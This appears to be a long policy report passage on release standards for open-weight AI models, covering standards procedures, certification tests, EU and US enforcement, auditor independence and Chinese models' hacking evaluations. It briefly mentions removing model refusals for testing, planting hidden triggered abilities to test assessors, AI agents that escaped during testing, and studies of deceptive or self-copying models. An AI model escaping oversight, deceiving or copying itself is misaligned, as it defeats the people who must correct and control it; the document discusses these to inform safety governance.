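| International Workshop Agreement | The registered participants, by consensus | At least 90 days' notice, then as long as the workshop needs | 6 years |
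| Outside text adopted as a full standard (ISO/IEC) | Two-thirds to start, then the usual double threshold | Ballots of 4 and 12 weeks, then up to 6 weeks to publish | No limit |
| Technical Specification (CEN) | 55% of votes cast, from countries with 65% of the voting countries' population | Drafting, then a 12-week vote | No limit, but a review every 3 years |
| Workshop agreement (CEN) | The participants | At least 30 days' notice, then as long as the workshop needs | 6 years |

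A PAS is much easier to approve than an International Standard. If all 45 participating members of SC 42 voted, a PAS would need 23 votes in favor, compared with 34 for an International Standard. A PAS can contain requirements as well as advice, so a committee could include a release criterion in one.

The quickest route starts with a finished text. If a safety institute had already published a release standard, the chair of SC 42 could put it directly to an eight-week PAS ballot. Members would have to vote again if they wanted more than editorial changes.

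The European versions are less useful here. CEN's *Technical Specifications (TS)* gives a default of 52 weeks to reach the final vote. A workshop could start much sooner, but CEN does not let workshops deal with safety, which presumably rules out a release standard. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), the third European standards body, has a lighter procedure. ETSI says the technical group responsible for a subject can adopt a specification by itself, while a European standard needs a weighted vote of countries.

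### Three interim texts that became standards

| Subject | First text | Specification | Formal standard | Months from first text to formal standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer devices | UK code, October 2018 | ETSI TS 103 645, February 2019 | EN 303 645, June 2020 | 20 |
| Cyber security of AI | UK code, January 2025 | ETSI TS 104 223, April 2025 | EN 304 223, December 2025 | 11 |
| Automated driving | ISO/PAS 21448, January 2019 | The PAS itself | ISO 21448, June 2022 | 41 |

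The British government's 2018 code covered internet-connected products such as cameras and baby monitors. The first of its 13 guidelines was to stop using default passwords. ETSI turned the code into a specification within four months and into a European standard 16 months later. A British law took effect in April 2024, 66 months after the code, and made only three of the code's main points compulsory. Manufacturers may not use universal default passwords, must give people a way to report security flaws, and must say how long they will provide security updates.

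The government used the same method for AI, publishing a code in January 2025, and ETSI moved faster this time. ETSI completed the specification, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), on 15 April. A draft European standard followed in September and the final version in December, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The 11 months from code to standard are less than a third of the time ISO allows a project just to reach its final vote.

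ETSI probably managed this because the text is only about 16 pages long and sets baseline duties that few security specialists would dispute. ETSI (2026) describes it as a way to protect AI systems from threats such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. A developer could protect a model well against attackers and still publish weights that help people make a weapon.

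ISO/PAS 21448 covers car accidents that happen when nothing has broken, such as when a camera mistakes a white lorry for bright sky. The PAS concentrated on driver assistance, and the full standard extended the method to fully automated driving. Manufacturers still choose their own criteria for acceptable risk. The successor to a 2024 PAS on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals has reached the final-draft stage, so ISO is close to converting that specification too.

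### How well the precedents fit open weights

Consumer devices are a poor comparison for open-weight models. A manufacturer that sells a camera with a security flaw can send out an update, and shops can stop selling the camera. Old devices also break and get thrown away. This made Britain's wait of five and a half years for a law tolerable, although many people bought insecure cameras in the meantime. An inspector can also check for a default password in minutes, whereas evaluators still disagree about how hard they should try to attack a model before calling it safe.

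The AI security standard covers the products that a release standard should cover, but it mostly addresses a different danger. The European version, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026), also exempts academics who build and test AI systems purely for research and won't deploy them. This is reasonable for a model that stays in a university, but it would be risky in a release standard because anyone can deploy a model once its weights are published. A release standard should therefore apply the exemption only to weights that remain private.

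Automated driving is the closest comparison to open-weight release, because manufacturers have to search for dangerous situations before sale and can't list them all in advance. The PAS shows that a committee can start with a narrow part of such a problem and widen the scope later. But carmakers can recall cars or change their software, and they learned from cars on the road while the PAS was in use.

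Standards committees often start with mild requirements and tighten them as they gain experience. An interim standard for open weights can't rely on learning from mistakes in this way for the worst dangers. For those, it would be safer to start with a wide safety margin and narrow it as the tests improve, because a developer can publish a wrongly blocked model later. The standard could start with mild requirements for other dangers.

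### A fast track that damaged trust

Office Open XML, the file format behind Microsoft's Word and Excel, shows how a quick procedure can undermine a standard's legitimacy. Microsoft took the format to Ecma International, an industry consortium, where two Microsoft employees chaired the committee working on it. The text grew from 2,000 pages to about 6,000. Ecma approved it in December 2006 and submitted it to the fast track that ISO and the IEC then ran.

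It failed the first ballot in September 2007. Of the 32 participating members that voted yes or no, 17 (53%) supported it, short of the required two-thirds. Of all the votes cast, 26% were against, just over the 25% limit. National bodies also sent in 1,027 distinct comments.

Delegates met for five days in February 2008 to settle 873 proposed changes. They discussed about a fifth of them and voted on the rest without discussion. Enough countries then switched sides for the standard to pass with 75% of participating members in favour. South Africa, Brazil, India and Venezuela appealed, but ISO's head said the process had followed the rules, and the appeals failed.

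Some people also complained about how countries had reached their positions. Sweden cancelled its vote because one company had voted more than once. Microsoft told the Swedish standards body that an employee had offered two partners "marketing contributions" for joining the committee and voting in favour. Microsoft said this was against its policy and that the offer had been withdrawn. The Swedish body later changed its rules to require members to take part in the work before voting.

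ISO and the IEC published the standard in November 2008, 23 months after Ecma approved it. The fast-track process was not very quick, and it left many people suspicious of the result.

Under the current ISO/IEC rules, hundreds of changes could no longer go through in a week. If comments on an outside text call for immediate changes, the quick adoption process ends, and the text can continue only through the normal procedure. An outside organisation can still become a "Recognized Submitter" if two-thirds of the voting members agree, which lets it put its own texts forward for two years at first. SAFA, the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, could apply for this status.

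People who disliked Microsoft's format could use another one, but a release standard would stop companies from publishing expensive models. A developer that suspected its competitors of packing the vote would therefore have a strong reason to reject the result. SAFA could reduce that suspicion by letting open-weight developers help write the text before it went to ISO, and the Swedish rule on participation would also help.

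### Designing for change

Critics worry that an early standard would lock in poor tests. Laboratories invest in equipment and accreditation, developers tune their models to the test, and both then have reasons to resist a better one. The adoption rules also discourage changes, because insisting on one would end the quick procedure for adopting an outside text. A country that finds a moderately bad test in such a text may prefer to save its objection for a later revision.

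Separating duties from tests would deal with much of this problem. The duty to measure what a model can do after a realistic attacker has modified it could stay the same for years, while a particular set of biology questions might be useful for six months. If the questions are in an annex with its own edition number, evaluators can replace them without revising the whole standard.

ISO and the IEC already have a similar procedure. Some of their standards are databases, and members can vote on changes to single entries. The process normally takes about 28 weeks: up to 4 for preparation, 8 for comments, up to 4 for revision, 6 for the vote, up to 4 for the report on the vote and up to 2 for final editing. An ordinary revision can take up to 36 months to reach its final vote. But an open-weight model may match a closed one within three months, so safety institutes would have to handle the urgent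 tests.

This gives the institutes a lot of power, because changing a test can change the limit without anyone voting on it. Suppose the limit is a score of 55 and the institutes introduce harder questions. Every model now scores lower, so models that were too dangerous to pass the old test can pass the new one. To prevent this, the institutes could run both tests on the same group of older models. If models that scored 55 on the old test score about 50 on the new one, the new limit should be 50.

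Another worry is that temporary rules become permanent. This can happen with a Technical Specification, which an ISO or IEC committee can renew any number of times, for up to 12 years at a time. CEN's committees must justify each three-year renewal, but they can also renew indefinitely. A PAS is better in this respect because its committee must convert or withdraw it after six years, or sooner if the committee sets an earlier date. People who consider release standards premature should prefer a document that lapses unless its supporters make the case for it again.

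A PAS lasts 72 months at most, and its expiry is dangerous if nothing is ready to replace it, so the committee needs to plan the replacement early. A full standard can take about 44 months from proposal ballot to publication under the normal procedure, or 56 with the permitted extension. The committee should therefore propose the full standard within about 15 months of publishing the PAS.

Conflicting versions are harder to avoid, since ISO and the IEC allow competing PAS on the same subject, and a developer could pick the easiest. Faveri and colleagues point out that new AI rules that differ from existing ones can improve on them but add confusion, while rules that copy existing ones keep things simple but entrench them. Some variety is useful while the tests are immature, because two institutes may find different weaknesses. Competing PAS could set the same duties and limits and differ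 only in their tests, with developers required to pass every approved test for a given danger.

Europe has a stronger remedy for conflicting standards at the formal stage. When CEN-CENELEC adopt a European standard, national bodies must withdraw any standards that conflict with it, and they normally can't publish new ones while the work is under way. Such a freeze would be a mistake at the interim stage, because a slow European project could stop a national body from issuing a better standard. European Technical Specifications don't normally impose one.

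Certificates could also reassure people without protecting them. A bank's managers might see that a model has passed and skip their own checks, or a minister might conclude that the problem is solved. A certificate should therefore avoid the word "safe". It should identify the exact file and the edition of the tests, and state how much effort the evaluators put into the attack and the highest score they got. If the next edition of the tests shows that an earlier verdict was wrong, the institutes should say so publicly, even though nobody can recall the model.

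Regular updates aren't enough, because an important discovery may come the day after a new edition. Several events should trigger an early revision:

- A closed model shows a dangerous ability that the tests don't cover.
- Somebody gets much more dangerous help from a certified model than the evaluators did.
- Models beat human experts on a test.
- Two competent laboratories reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

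CEN-CENELEC have an emergency procedure of this kind. If a national body discovers an urgent safety problem while the freeze on national standards applies, it can propose an amendment, and the process must finish within four months. That is fast for a formal body, although an open-weight model could still catch up sooner.

### An illustration

Purely as an illustration, with invented deadlines, a release standard for open weights might look like this:

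| Part | What it contains | Who can change it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Test the model with its refusals removed. If it comes near a limit, fine-tune it further and let an outside team repeat the work. State in advance which result would stop the release. Sign the weights. | The standards committee | Three years, renewable once |
| Limits | A ceiling for each of the worst dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and a marginal-risk rule below it | The governments taking part | Until they change it |
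| Tests | Secret questions, public descriptions of the methods, and a pass mark for each test | A group of safety institutes | Six months |
| Certificate | The file's digital fingerprint, the edition of the tests, the attack effort and the highest score | The standards committee | It covers one file and no later version |

Suppose the first edition of the tests comes out in January 2027. In March, a closed model guides a novice through a laboratory step that the tests don't cover. This triggers a revision, and the institutes have 60 days to add a test. They finish in May. If open-weight models lag closed ones by three months, the shortest estimate, one with the same ability is ready in June, and it has to pass the new test before its developer publishes it.

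Sixty days is a very tight deadline. The DualChem benchmark took at least 19 months, so the institutes would probably manage only a rough test, with experts watching novices attempt a few dozen tasks. If they missed the deadline, models near the limit would stay hosted until a test existed. Models far below the limit could still be released under the old edition, so slow institutes couldn't block every university and start-up.

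A finished model could be subject to the duties and limits in force when its training began, so that developers can plan, unless governments had since lowered a limit because of a new danger of mass death. The tests would be those in force on the day of release. Because the institutes adjust the pass marks, a new test should measure the same limit more accurately without making it stricter.

The institutes could publish the first version themselves and then offer the duties, limits and certificate rules to SC 42 as a PAS. Turning the PAS into a full standard might weaken the text, because it would need the support of 34 countries instead of 23, and countries would argue most about the ceilings. A PAS also can't conflict with an International Standard, so a full standard with looser ceilings could force the committee to withdraw the stricter PAS. The institutes should therefore keep their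 own version available outside ISO, so that governments and customers can keep asking for it.

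## What makes a release standard enforceable?

A release standard becomes enforceable when someone with power over the developer penalizes ignoring it. Standards bodies can't do this themselves. ISO can publish a requirement to test models with their refusals removed, but it takes a law, a court, a customer or a hosting site to penalize a developer for skipping the test. With open weights, the penalty also has to come early enough to prevent publication, and most existing legal powers apply only afterward.

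### How a voluntary requirement becomes binding

In the EU, a developer that follows a harmonised standard gets the presumption of conformity described earlier once the Commission has checked the standard and cited it in the Official Journal. The presumption applies only to what the standard covers. If a standard covered risk assessment but left out fine-tuning tests, following it would not give the developer a presumption of conformity on fine-tuning.

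A law that depends on a standard can be delayed if the standard is late. When the European standards for high-risk systems ran late, legislators postponed the duties. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed and no longer depend on when the standards appear. A release law should also set fixed dates, because otherwise a committee could delay the duty by not finishing the standard.

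A legislature can also make a standard effectively mandatory by referring to it in a law. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung describe the usual American sequence, in which industry safety experts agree on good practice, a private standards body writes it up by consensus, and the government incorporates the result into its rules. They consider this process a main source of compulsory safety measures in the United States, though not necessarily the best one. Employees of the affected companies do much of the writing, and the standards body isn't accountable to voters.

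For AI, the biggest drawback is that a US federal agency incorporates one dated edition of a standard, and later editions have no legal force until the agency amends its rule. A regulation that named January's biology test would still require it in December, after developers had trained their models on the questions. Keeping the tests in a separate document, as in the earlier illustration, would avoid this problem.

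Buyers can impose a standard by contract. A health ministry could accept bids only for models with a current certificate, check that the file it receives is the certified one, and cancel the contract if it isn't. In some industries, a few dominant buyers have pushed their suppliers into certification this way. Roberts and Ziosi expect this to be harder in AI, because general-purpose models serve so many sectors that buyers' power is dispersed. Open weights weaken that power further, because the ministry pays whoever installs and runs the model, and the developer, having given the weights away, may have no contract the ministry could cancel.

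Courts can also use a standard when deciding negligence cases. The victim has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and so caused the harm. A published standard can help show what reasonable care involves, because the victim's lawyer can point to a recommended test that the developer skipped. Following a weak standard is not a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though many other tugs also lacked them.

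Causation is much harder to prove, because the victim of an attack would have to trace it to a model that a stranger had modified and run on a private computer, then persuade a court to hold the developer liable for the stranger's crime. If the attack killed thousands of people, the damages would also exceed what most developers own.

Insurance adds pressure only where developers fear being sued. If an insurer expects a 1% chance of a $500 million claim from a release, it has to charge at least $5 million. If certification reduces the chance to 0.2%, the minimum falls to $1 million, and the developer could save up to $4 million. But insurers have little experience of claims over open-weight models, so these percentages would be guesses for some years.

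### Writing a requirement that somebody can check

All these routes need a requirement clear enough that two competent assessors, working separately from the same evidence, would reach the same verdict. "Assess misuse risk before release" fails this test. A developer could comply with a two-page memo, and nobody could prove that the memo was inadequate. A testable version, with invented numbers, might read:

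> In the 60 days before publishing a model's weights, the developer shall give the exact file to an accredited, independent assessor. The assessor shall remove the model's refusals and confirm that the modified model complies with at least 95% of a fixed set of harmful requests. The assessor shall then run the current edition of the named biology test five times, with the listed tools, and record every score. The developer shall not publish the file if any score exceeds 55. Both parties shall keep the file's digital fingerprint, the attack code and data, and the full test logs for ten years.

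The check on compliance shows whether the attack worked, so an assessor can't pass a model by attacking it badly. The fingerprint stops a developer from submitting one file and publishing another. The logs let a second assessor repeat the test or find out later why the first assessor missed something.

Judging the model by its highest score also partly serves as a safety margin. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that scores have a standard deviation of 4 points around the true value, and that the errors in the five runs are independent. A model whose true score is exactly 55 has a 50% chance of passing each run, so it passes all five only 3% of the time. A model with a true score of 50 passes all five 57% of the time. With a single run, the assessor would need a pass mark of about 48 to get similar protection, and the model with a true score of 50 would pass only 31% of the time. Five runs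 therefore protect the public about as well while blocking fewer acceptable models. They don't help if the test itself is wrong, because the same error then affects every run.

Developers will prepare for exactly what a precise clause measures, so a standard should also require assessors to report any other serious danger they find and let an authority act on the report. Assessors would disagree more about this requirement than about a precise clause, but without it the standard would not cover dangers its writers hadn't thought of.

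### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to its online edition of the Act, *Article 91* lets it request documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model directly or through independent experts, with access to the model and its source code. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the rules, in force since 10 August, on how developers give access and how the Commission selects experts.

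The strongest powers are in *Article 93*. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern. The article doesn't set this condition for restricting a model, so as worded, the Commission could restrict a model more quickly.

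*Article 101* allows fines for developers that intentionally or negligently refuse such a request, break the Act's rules, give misleading information or deny access to a model. The maximum is €15 million, or 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million. A start-up with €20 million in annual revenue could therefore be fined up to three-quarters of that amount, although the fine must be proportionate. The developer can respond to the preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

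These powers apply to open-weight developers whether or not they signed the Code of Practice. It is less clear whether the Commission can use them to stop a release. Developers don't need the Commission's approval to publish, but they must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The Commission could therefore learn about a model before its weights are public and ask the developer to withhold them. It is not known whether the Court would accept such a request for a model that isn't yet on the market.

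After publication, a recall could remove the official download and perhaps the copies on hosting sites, but not those on private machines.

The AI Office sent its first information requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and post-release monitoring. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The second set may matter to open-weight developers, because even those that qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption must publish a summary.

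On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a European Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said it had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Those cases concern agents that escaped during testing, so they will not settle how the Commission would treat a dangerous open-weight release.

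The European Commission may hesitate to use its strongest powers under the AI Act. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that President Trump has accused the EU of "robbing" American companies through its technology fines, and that a Commission official promised a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to be firm, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

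Outside reports can help the Commission find problems. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on general-purpose models. An employee who knows that a developer has skipped a test could report it before the developer releases the weights, whereas a company building on the model will usually find a problem only after downloading it.

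### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model. The law applies to both open and closed models, but its threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about a thirtieth of the computation in California's threshold, so the law would not cover a developer whose largest model used that much.

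California's SB 53 can make a developer's own release limit binding. If the developer's framework rules out releasing any model that scores above 55, and it releases one that scores 60, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for the violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year. But the developer can raise the limit before the release, as long as it publishes and explains the change.

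New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires published safety frameworks and incident reports. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban. California's governor vetoed a bill with a similar ban in 2024. Lawmakers in both states have therefore voted for something close to a release criterion, but neither state has one in force.

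Illinois SB 315 adds audits from 2028. An auditor could find that a developer had ignored its own limit, and the developer might then be more careful with its next model. But no one could recall weights published before the first audits.

Two other California bills introduced in 2025 concern the people and organisations that assess AI systems. SB 813 originally proposed that private bodies approved by the attorney general would certify AI models, and that certified developers would have a defence in injury lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, with rules on their conduct and conflicts of interest.

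| Measure | Does it reach open-weight developers? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, above its computing threshold | No, the penalty follows the breach |
| RAISE Act | Yes, the largest ones | No, the final version dropped the ban |
| Illinois SB 315 | It should, because the audits concern the developer, however it distributes its models | An audit doesn't block a release by itself |
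| SB 813, as introduced | Yes, if they seek a certificate | No, a developer could publish without one |
| AB 1405, as introduced | Indirectly, through their auditors | No |

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to publish a framework and undergo annual audits, according to Amuse on X's commentary *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. The largest developers would also have to hire assessors licensed by the Department of Commerce to judge whether the framework was good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. This second requirement would apply only to companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, which would exclude many open-weight developers, however capable their models were.

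The bill's emergency powers against imminent catastrophic risk might stop a release. But Zvi notes in *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill doesn't require developers to reduce the risk below any particular level. It also permanently overrides state laws and gives enforcement to a single Commerce official, so nobody else could step in if that official wasn't interested in enforcing it.

The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker than any of these laws because it is voluntary. A company that skipped its promised audit would mainly risk embarrassment. Public promises can sometimes acquire legal force because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, but applying this to a one-page political document would be a stretch.

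### Who audits the auditors?

In most industries, a national accreditation body checks testing laboratories, and accreditation bodies from other countries review its work. The general standard for these laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, requires them to show that their staff are competent and their results valid. It suits a release test better than ISO/IEC 42006, which is for firms that certify management systems, because a firm that is excellent at checking records may not know how to fine-tune a model.

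An accreditation body could test whether laboratories can find hidden dangerous abilities in a model. It could train a model to have a known dangerous ability, hide the ability behind refusals or a trigger, and send the model to each laboratory seeking accreditation. A laboratory that reported the model safe would fail. Repeating the test every year with a new model would show whether assessors were keeping up with attackers.

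Even a skilled assessor needs access to the weights, permission to modify them, and records of the developer's own tests. Outsiders rarely get all this, and they may face legal trouble for trying. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter in March 2024 asking for legal protection for independent AI evaluation. It says that people who look for security flaws in ordinary software already have such protection. A release standard can make access a condition of certification, but protecting evaluators from lawsuits would take a law or a promise from the developer.

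Independence is harder to arrange, because the developer usually chooses and pays the assessor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested a remedy for the same problem in pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories hired their own auditors, as usual, while others had auditors who were assigned at random, paid from a central pool and had some of their readings rechecked. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. Testing an AI model is less routine than measuring smoke, but an assessor hired by the developer has the same incentive to report compliance. Having developers pay into a common fund and the accreditation body assign the assessor would deal with much of the problem.

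Expertise and independence also conflict in AI. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) writes that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new doctoral graduates in AI go to the private sector. Barring anyone who recently worked for a large developer would exclude many of the best evaluators. A more practical rule would bar people from assessing their former employer and its closest competitors for a few years.

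A shortage of assessors could block releases as effectively as a ban. Amuse on X describes a hypothetical inspection system with three qualified firms and a nine-month wait for every appointment. A rough calculation suggests that open-weight releases needn't face such delays. The RAND review described earlier covered 37 model families from about 16 months, or 28 a year. If a full assessment takes a team six weeks, one team can do eight a year, and four teams could handle them all. Demand would be lower still because most of these models would need only the first check, not a full assessment. Assessors would still need spare capacity, because developers often release rival models in the same few weeks.

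### Trading antitrust protection for tested releases

A government can also reward developers for following a standard. The largest American developers want protection from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. If several of them agreed not to publish models above a certain score, a court might treat this as an agreement to limit output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that agreements to slow AI development face this problem and that existing laws only partly protect such cooperation. O'Keefe and colleagues note that genuine standard-setting already gets special treatment, so companies take less risk by working through a standards body. There is still good reason for antitrust scrutiny because, as AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* puts it, a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model clears it.

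The Manhattan Institute memo *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes that Congress give developers the protection they want, both for cooperating on safety and against the copying of their models. In return, any developer that used this protection would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The memo's main aim is to compete with Chinese developers, whose open-weight models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones.

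This is attractive for enforcement because the evaluation comes before publication and the protection it earns continues afterwards. A developer that published without passing could lose that protection in every later dealing with its competitors, which might hurt more than a single fine. Unlike most proposals for release tests, this one would also give supporters of open weights something they want.

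If a developer has promised the public a model by June and the evaluators find a problem in May, everyone involved has a reason to pass the model anyway. Congress would have to excuse developers whose models failed, while making it hard for them to fail on purpose to keep their models closed. The evaluators would also need a limit, and nobody has agreed on one. Gupta, Fuller and Speer accept that the models would have to be strong enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and hard to exploit for copying the developer's best work. They think such models exist, but only within a narrow range.

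The trade offers nothing to a developer that doesn't want to cooperate with its competitors. It would therefore work best for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and do little to restrain a company that earns its money from open weights.

### Acting before the first download

If publishing a model's weights is worth €200 million to a company with a turnover of €5 billion, the company would still gain €50 million after paying the highest fine the Commission could impose for the breach, which is €150 million. Legislators could raise the maximum, but that wouldn't deter a start-up that expects to go bankrupt unless its next model succeeds. A fine also doesn't retrieve the published weights. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the July letter in favour of open weights from Nvidia and other companies, acknowledges that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

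A law could deal with this by requiring a developer whose model came near the limit to send the authority its certificate 30 days before publishing the weights. If the certificate was missing or someone produced evidence that the test had failed, the authority could order a pause. If the authority did nothing, the developer could publish on the thirty-first day, so a slow authority couldn't delay a release indefinitely. NTIA proposed part of this in 2024, when it said the government should set criteria for which models need testing before their weights become widely available.

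Many supporters of open weights would object to having to ask permission to publish. In the United States, a developer might argue that weights are a form of speech and that the government may not block their release in advance. Critics of the FRONTIER Act have also worried that a future regulator could lower its thresholds until they covered ordinary open models. That worry is reasonable, and writing the threshold into the law would be a good answer. But as Zvi argues, no law can both prevent catastrophes and let everyone upload any open model regardless of the danger.

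Hosting sites could quickly enforce a rule requiring a certificate for each released model. Before publishing a developer's files, Hugging Face could ask for the certificate, compare its fingerprint with the uploaded file and refuse a mismatch. It could do this under its own terms of use, without waiting for a law. MacCarthy argues that governments could also ban models that fail testing and apply the ban to hosting sites and to the cloud companies that rent out computers to run models. He answers the objection that only law-abiding people would obey by pointing to bans on guns and child abuse images, which are worth having even though criminals break them.

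The comparison is persuasive for casual users but much less so for a determined attacker, who needs only one copy. A developer can also avoid the sites. In 2023, the French company Mistral released models by posting a link to a file-sharing network. Once a dangerous model is public, a site that blocks it by fingerprint will miss any copy in which somebody has changed a single number.

Modified models are the biggest practical problem for the sites. The Manhattan Institute memo counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, and nobody could fully assess each one. A site could treat them like the start-up's customised models discussed earlier, and ask for a new test only after risky changes such as extra training on virology. It would have to rely partly on uploaders to report those changes. Nvidia, which plans to buy Hugging Face and would then run the check,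 has an interest in more open-weight releases, so an outside body should audit the site's refusals and approvals.

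## Can a standard work if major open-weight developers ignore it?

A release standard that some developers ignore can delay but not prevent the spread of a dangerous ability. Once one company publishes a model with that ability, anyone can download it, however careful the other companies were. How long the delay lasts depends on whether the open-weight developers closest to building such a model follow the standard. In 2026, those developers were mostly Chinese companies, over which foreign governments have limited power.

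### Kimi K3 and the GLM models

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. Within a day it overtook Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a widely watched leaderboard for building web interfaces, a first for a Chinese model, according to The Wire China. Moonshot says K3 still trails the best closed models overall.

K3's skill at coding did not make it good at hacking. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports Anthropic's tests of how well several models could turn software flaws into working attacks. K3 scored 0%. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, close to the 56 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A standard that sorted models by general ability could easily have missed this difference. The tests covered only hacking,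 so K3's score is no evidence about its abilities in biology.

Z.ai had published the weights of the previous version, GLM-5.2, on 16 June. The safety non-profit SaferAI tested it on tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. SaferAI judged the model to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that it refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

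Other evaluators broadly agree about GLM-5.2's hacking ability. Like AISI, the American testing centre (then called CAISI) found it comparable to Claude Opus 4.6. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* puts it in a similar range but describes it as less reliable. In Irregular's longest tests, it often got through the early stages of an attack but never finished one. It was probably more useful for assisting a hacker than for replacing one.

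The lack of refusals matters less than the capability results because, as CAISI points out, people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July, 22 days after the weights became public.

Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3. On 14 August it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks and had vetted security partners evaluate it, then released the weights under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This was a staged release, although no common standard required one. Two weeks is very little time to fix vulnerable software, but Z.ai evidently accepts that some models call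 for a delay.

### What China requires

Chinese rules on generative AI mainly govern the content that publicly available services generate for their users. The national measures in force since August 2023 cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to that public. A company that runs a public chatbot in Shanghai therefore has duties that don't clearly apply when it uploads model weights for people abroad.

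China has gone further than Western governments in putting numbers into a safety standard for language models. Its cybersecurity standards committee issued security requirements in 2024 that became a national standard the next year. Under these requirements, a service should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer, but these tests cover only the model as shipped.

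The government's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, warns that flaws in an open model can spread to products built on it, and that criminals can adapt open models for their own purposes. The framework is guidance and sets no limit on release.

Chinese researchers also study the dangers a release test would have to cover. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, published a first set of results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The next edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), added experiments on deception, on agents that expand their own memory and tools, and on models that copy themselves when computing resources are scarce. An agreed international test could therefore build on work already done in China.

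China is also active in the formal standards bodies. It leads the drafting of 78 international AI standards in areas such as data governance and human–machine interaction, according to 南方网's *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (2026). That number doesn't show how many of the standards concern dangerous capabilities, but Chinese experts would clearly know how to help a release standard through a committee or slow it down.

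Signs that Beijing might limit open releases are weak. The day after K3 came out, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but also warned about AI's advance. The Wire China argues that limits may now be necessary. But Xi later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, as The Daily Jagran reported in *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Open models win users and goodwill for China in countries that can't afford closed ones, and Beijing will be reluctant to give that up. The best reason to expect some limit is China's self-interest, since criminals can use GLM-5.3 against a Chinese hospital as easily as an American one.

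### Who wants what

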